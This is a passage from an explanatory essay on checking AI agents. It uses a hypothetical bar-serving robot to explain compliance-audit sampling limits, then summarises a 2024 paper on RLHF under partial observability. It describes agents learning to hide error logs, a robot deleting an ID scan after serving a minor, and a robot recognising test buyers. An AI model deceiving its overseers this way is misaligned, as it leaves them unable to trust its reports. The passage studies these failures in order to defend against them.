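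Stronger claims need many more checks. To show that fewer than one serving in 1,000 is illegal, an inspector needs about 3,000 checks that find no violation. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is illegal, the inspector needs about 30,000. At the concert venue, where human staff spot-checked 1 per cent of attendees, 3 million people would have to attend for the staff to make that many checks. To establish that the robot never serves a minor, the inspector would have to check every serving.

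The limit also depends on what the inspector samples. If the 100 checks are test purchases by minors, the 3 per cent applies to minors who try to buy a drink. With 1,000 minors among 10,000 customers, the limit is about 30 illegal sales instead of 300.

The calculation so far assumes that a check always detects a violation. If checks detect only a share s of violations, the limit rises to about 3/(ns). Suppose the inspector asks customers for their cards, and half the minors the robot served have forgeries that also deceive the inspector. The limit for 100 clean checks then doubles to 5.9 per cent. If all of those minors have such forgeries, s is zero and a clean audit sets no limit, because the problem of identical records arises again and more checks of the same kind don't solve it.

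The checks also have to be representative. Twenty-four of 25 businesses in the same county refused to serve an 18-year-old working for the police in July 2025, according to the St. Mary's County Sheriff's Office's *Twenty-Four of 25 Businesses Pass Alcohol Compliance Checks in St. Mary's County* (2025). The checks began at about three o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon, when staff have time to check ID. Saturday night crowds would not rush a robot, but its camera would have to cope with worse light and more faces. The robot might also learn to recognise test buyers, in which case the tests would measure only how it treats them.

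Robots have one advantage over human staff here. If a hundred bars use identical robots in similar conditions, an inspector can pool their results. The inspector would have to start the count again after a software update that changes the robots' behaviour.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

People also check agents during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, a human rater compares two runs of the agent and chooses the better one. Software estimates the value of each run from many such choices and trains the agent to maximise it. Earlier analyses assumed that the rater sees everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens if the agent sees the full state and the rater sees only part of it.

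In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what they can see and prefers the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores this gap. If the same events always look the same to the rater, it trains the agent to produce runs that look as good as possible. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

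- *Deceptive inflation.* The rater overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, and the policy looks better as a result.
- *Overjustification.* The rater underestimates the agent's runs by less on average, but the policy is really worse, because the agent gives up something valuable to make its work visible.

They prove that if the truly best policy does not look best, the policy that looks best must have at least one of these faults. Neither fault, as defined, requires the agent to intend anything.

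In their main example, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. A rater who rarely suspects a hidden error will prefer this log to one with an error message, so the agent learns to hide its errors. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious of missing messages, the agent learns to produce a long report that the rater would rather not read.

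Both faults could occur in a bar where the manager rates the robot from its log. Suppose the robot scans a card, finds that the customer is seventeen, serves the beer and deletes the scan. If the manager assumes that sales without a scan went to obviously older people, the sale will look like good service. If the manager instead distrusts every sale without a scan, the robot will scan pensioners' cards too, and the queue will grow even if the manager would have preferred a shorter one.

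An obvious remedy is to account for the rater's limited view during training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard RLHF had learned the wrong policy. Training with an exact model of the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors.

The deeper cause of that failure is that the rater's choices may not contain the missing information. Suppose the manager sees only that the robot sold a beer and believes that one customer in ten is a minor. If a sale to an adult is worth *a* and a sale to a minor is worth *m*, the manager's choices reveal only the average, 0.9*a* + 0.1*m*. The usual values of +1 and −10 give an average of −0.1, but so do −1 for an adult and +8 for a minor, so the manager would make the same choices with either pair. A robot that could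 see ages and learned the second pair would serve only minors.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly which differences in value remain hidden in this way. If none do, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They also note that a rater who reasoned perfectly and already knew the agent's policy and how its environment works could calculate how well the policy does on average without seeing anything, but they regard this case as unrealistic.

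One remedy they suggest is to let raters question the agent about what they could not see, though nobody yet knows how to ensure that the answers reflect what the agent knows. Another is to combine many ratings based on a partial view, which are easy to collect, with a few based on a full view, which are harder to collect. In the bar, the manager could see the customer's card for some sales. This would take far fewer checks than an audit, because the manager only has to show that selling to a minor is bad, not measure how rarely it happens. However, the training software can apply what it has learned only if it has the age of every customer the robot serves in training.
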